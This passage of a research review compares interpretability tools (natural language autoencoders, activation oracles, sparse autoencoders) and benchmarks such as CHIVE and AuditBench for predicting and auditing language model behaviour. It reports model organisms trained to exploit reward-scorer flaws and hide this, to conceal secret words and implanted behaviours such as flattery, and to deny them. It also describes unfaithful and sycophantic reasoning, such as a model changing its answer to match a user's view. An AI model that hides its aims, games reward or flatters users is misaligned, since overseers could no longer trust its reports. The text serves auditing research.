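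Šekrst and Geld conclude that independent checks are missing in the cases where auditors need them most, such as hidden aims and deception. That seems too strong, because their proposal would work in some of those cases. In that proposal, a researcher edits the part of an explanation that describes a state's purpose. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the description predicts. This test requires a clear prediction about behaviour but no direct access to the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld also want tools to show the two parts of an explanation separately and to report how often the checkable claims are false.

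### The verbaliser's own knowledge

A verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can add facts that the activation doesn't contain. If the activation encodes only the Eiffel Tower and the explanation mentions Paris, "Paris" may have come from the verbaliser.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with methods older than NLAs. One, Latent Interpretation Tuning, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Another, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the prompt of a model without such training. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, Latent Interpretation Tuning answered 64 per cent correctly and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same model also got 64 per cent when given only the original text. Ministral 8B got 68 per cent from the text alone, compared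 with 61 per cent using Latent Interpretation Tuning and 27 per cent using Patchscopes.

Good scores on such questions therefore don't show that a method extracts anything from the target model beyond the model's input. Li and colleagues then used verbalisers that had learned facts the target model hadn't. These verbalisers often used those facts in their answers, which made the target appear to have learned them too.

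An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of its target, so the two encode mostly the same facts, and it is harder to tell which of them a statement came from. This complicates one of Anthropic's main results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents about an Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, then trained further to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, automated auditors with an NLA discovered this hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without one.

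Some of the explanations named the Oxford study, which didn't appear in the data used to train the NLA. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it had already learned about the study. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned may not care which copy supplied the information. The source matters for faithfulness, though, because the activation at that token may not have contained the information.

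The clearest evidence that explanations contain information from the activation comes from cases where the verbaliser couldn't have learned the answer in training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each retrained model's and gave the difference to an NLA built for the original model. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the retrained models, although the verbaliser had never been trained on that word's special role.

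Blasi Núñez and colleagues also added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across four models, 80 to 87 per cent of the explanations named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In some of these analogies, the activation for the third word alone never led the verbaliser to the expected word, but the combined activation did in 77 to 82 per cent of explanations. These experiments show that the verbaliser responds to the content of an activation, but they only check for single words, and most of an NLA explanation consists of longer claims.

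## CHIVE: whether three tools help predict a model's behaviour

If an explanation correctly identifies why a model did something odd, it should help people predict when the model will do it again. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test explanation tools this way, as a large-scale version of the counterfactual simulatability test that Chen and colleagues used. They tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation oracles, and scored each tool only on how much it improved predictions compared with reading the conversation alone.

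### From an odd answer to a true or false claim

CHIVE starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, searches the answers for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes/no question for checking whether an answer shows the behaviour.

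Opus then investigates the cause by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new answers, and measuring how often the behaviour occurs in them. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments, including some meant to rule out other causes.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies "max" by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds the product down, and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually wrote that the number was between 2 and 9. Opus tried several edits, including these.

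| Edit to the prompt | Wrong answers out of 30 | Change (percentage points) | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | – | – |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 1 | 83 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 13 | 43 | In between |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 17 | 30 | In between |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 22 | 13 | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 28 | 7 | False |

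Gemma evidently relied on the names, which suggest a range, more than on the arithmetic.

CHIVE turns each investigation into at most two true and two false claims. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE labels a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. It drops claims that fall in between, so chance variation among 30 answers rarely decides a label. The false claims are plausible because each comes from a hypothesis that Opus chose to test.

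Opus also writes an explanation of the cause, but Karvonen and colleagues don't treat it as the truth. For example, Opus's report on randomNum rejects the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug, even though asking Gemma to look for bugs halved the errors.

The team removed a claim if its mechanism was vague, its edit changed several things at once, or its result didn't recur when they repeated the edit. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

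### Activation oracles

An NLA writes a general description of an activation, whereas an activation oracle lets the user choose what to ask about it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed the oracle method from Latent Interpretation Tuning by training on more varied questions.

Like an NLA's verbaliser, the oracle starts as a copy of the target model and receives activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt. After the oracle's second layer, the program takes the activation *h* at each placeholder and adds the target's activation *v*, rescaled to the same length:

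*h* → *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions the target had received, answering yes/no questions about a text (such as whether a film review is positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

The team then tested oracles on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The results were closer on a test with hidden instructions, at 59 and 52 per cent. The team also reports that oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty.

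Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby tokens, so it may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda call this text inversion in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). To test for it, they gave Qwen3 32B two versions of maths problems, one with a necessary piece of information and one without. They found 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that fitted naturally into the model's reasoning in both versions. For 53 of them, the oracle gave the same verdict in both versions, and it never identified what was missing. This is good evidence of text inversion only under the test's assumption that the activations at those tokens recorded that something was missing.

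Part of the problem is that the oracles tend to answer "No". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an original oracle whether a user's opinion had influenced a model's reasoning. Its answers were right only half the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" ranked influenced cases above uninfluenced ones 83 per cent of the time. Their improved training reduced vague answers and invented details, but they write that in many settings people could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

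### Predictions with and without a tool

In the main CHIVE test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline, it has nothing else to go on. In the other versions, it can use one tool up to five times before answering:

- With the oracle, it chooses part of the conversation and asks a question about the activations there.
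- With the NLA, it selects up to 32 tokens and gets a description of the activation at each.
- With the SAE, it also selects up to 32 tokens, and gets the labels of the 15 most active features at each.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with predictors from two other companies. As in the test with the § sign, the score is the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
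|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not improve Opus's predictions when the target was Qwen3-8B.

The team searched for a setting in which the tools helped. Allowing two to ten tool calls, or 16 to 64 tokens per call, changed Opus's score by −0.012 to +0.004, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 also adjusted the prompts and settings overnight, without success. The result was the same on the unfiltered Gemma claims and when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering.

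### Topics without causes

To find out why, the team took 479 claims about Gemma where the edit did change the behaviour, and had a model read the NLA's descriptions for each. It found the edited feature explicitly named as the cause of the behaviour in only three cases (0.6 per cent). Searching every token, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2 per cent. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor had to infer whether one caused the other.

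Weaker hints of a causal link were more common, appearing for 47 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. But adding them to the predictions made from the conversation alone improved the score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the conversation.

The NLA still changed the predictor's answers, usually towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

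Three examples from earlier runs show how this happens. In one, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that the edit would make no difference.

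The same reasoning failed for a story about a television actor who "gave the crew more than expected". Gemma wrote about secret charitable donations, but no longer did so when the team changed "crew" to "fans". The description at "crew" didn't mention charity, so the predictor wrongly expected the change to have no effect. A topic's absence from the description at a word is therefore weak evidence that the word played no role in the model writing about that topic.

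In the third example, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the team changed the default. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. Since xqc is a famous streamer, those descriptions may well have been accurate, even though they led the predictor away from the real cause.

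### A test of prediction, not of faithfulness

CHIVE doesn't measure faithfulness directly. A tool that faithfully reports the topic of an activation gets no credit if the topic is obvious from the conversation. The claims also concern when a behaviour occurs, not the internal steps behind it. For example, knowing whether Claude really carries the 1 when it adds wouldn't help anyone predict its answer to a sum it gets right.

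The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because editing the prompt would reveal the answer, and editing activations would nearly reveal it. This excludes experiments like the rabbit-to-mouse edit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which are the best evidence for NLAs. The test also leaves out attribution graphs, which are meant to show how one feature influences another.

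A tool might also fail to help because the predictor ignores it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the category names, apparently by classifying the texts themselves, and explanations added little. For a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words like "teeth" and another with words like "Professor", but the score was 0.712 with either.

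That is a less likely explanation for CHIVE's result, because the tools did change the predictors' answers. There also seemed to be room for higher scores. For Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, the tools didn't help even on the claims where the baseline was unsure. However, nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without trying them.

Researchers often recommend these tools for suggesting possible causes of a behaviour, rather than for deciding which one is right. The CHIVE team questions this use too. They gave Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which both predate the NLA paper, descriptions of four odd behaviours from it, including the reply in Russian to an English message, but not the causes. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions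 knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. The experiment still weakens the case that researchers needed the NLA to think of these causes.

### Auditing games

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure whether a tool helps an investigator find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 behaviours between them, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model by chatting with it, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

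With chat alone, Haiku found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Whether a tool helped depended on how the team had trained the model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The same tools lowered the average by almost four percentage points on models that received the stricter kind.

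SAEs provided little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, Haiku succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with either of two tools that generate many varied prompts and collect the model's outputs. One of these prompting tools also had the best overall result, at 58 per cent. *AuditBench* therefore only partly supports the CHIVE paper's statement that such tools provide "clear uplift" in auditing games.

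Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the difference. When a model has a secret word, the word doesn't appear in the conversation, so it stands out in the tool's output. In the randomNum case, the names "max" and "min" are already visible, and the question is whether they caused the error. A list of what an activation contains may not help answer that.

Finding a secret may not require a trained tool. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a language model a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text it came from. The model looked up texts with similar activations and identified what they had in common. This method matched or beat SAEs and activation oracles on several tasks, including finding secrets.

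### Asking the model itself

A simpler approach is to ask the model why it gave an answer. Researchers often test whether the explanation is faithful by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful explanations by showing that models interpret evidence selectively to justify an answer that something else in the prompt had influenced.

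CHIVE found similar cases without planted hints. A user asked Qwen3-8B to write a story about two shows from a list of 14, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the team moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Training can make models more open about hints. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". They rewarded a model's reasoning if a second model could use it to predict what the first would answer without the hint. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b argued that it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your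 perspective" and answered no.

This training raised a score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points. The score combines how often the second model detects real influence with how often it avoids false alarms. On more general changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from changes in the model's answers and not from better explanations. In a test on Qwen3-235B, the score for hints against an answer rose only from 53 to 57, while the score for hints in favour of one rose from 34 to 72.

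CHIVE provides more varied training material. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, each on roughly 40,000 claims about its own conversations. The models had to say whether an edit would change their behaviour. On new claims, both scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation.

The training also improved the models' predictions about the effect of hints, which it hadn't targeted. In one test, users gave their opinion on a moral dispute, and each model had to predict whether its answer would change if that opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change every time. Afterwards, it did so in 82 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9 per cent where it hadn't. The larger model still rarely predicted a change, even in cases where the opinion had changed its answer (11 per cent).

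The training seems to have taught these models patterns that an outside observer could also learn, so they may not be examining their own internal states. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the two models swapped.

*AuditBench* has also been used to test self-reports. *WaXup* (2026) describes training models to report behaviours implanted in them. With the standard method, the models quickly memorised the 520 training examples, each of which was a modified model. Adding averages of these modified models to the training data produced more correct reports on *AuditBench*.

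Explanations in the model's own words are harder to improve than yes/no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models to explain their behaviour and suggest edits that would change it. These explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made stronger models' predictions worse, because the suggested edits were specific, stated confidently and often wrong.
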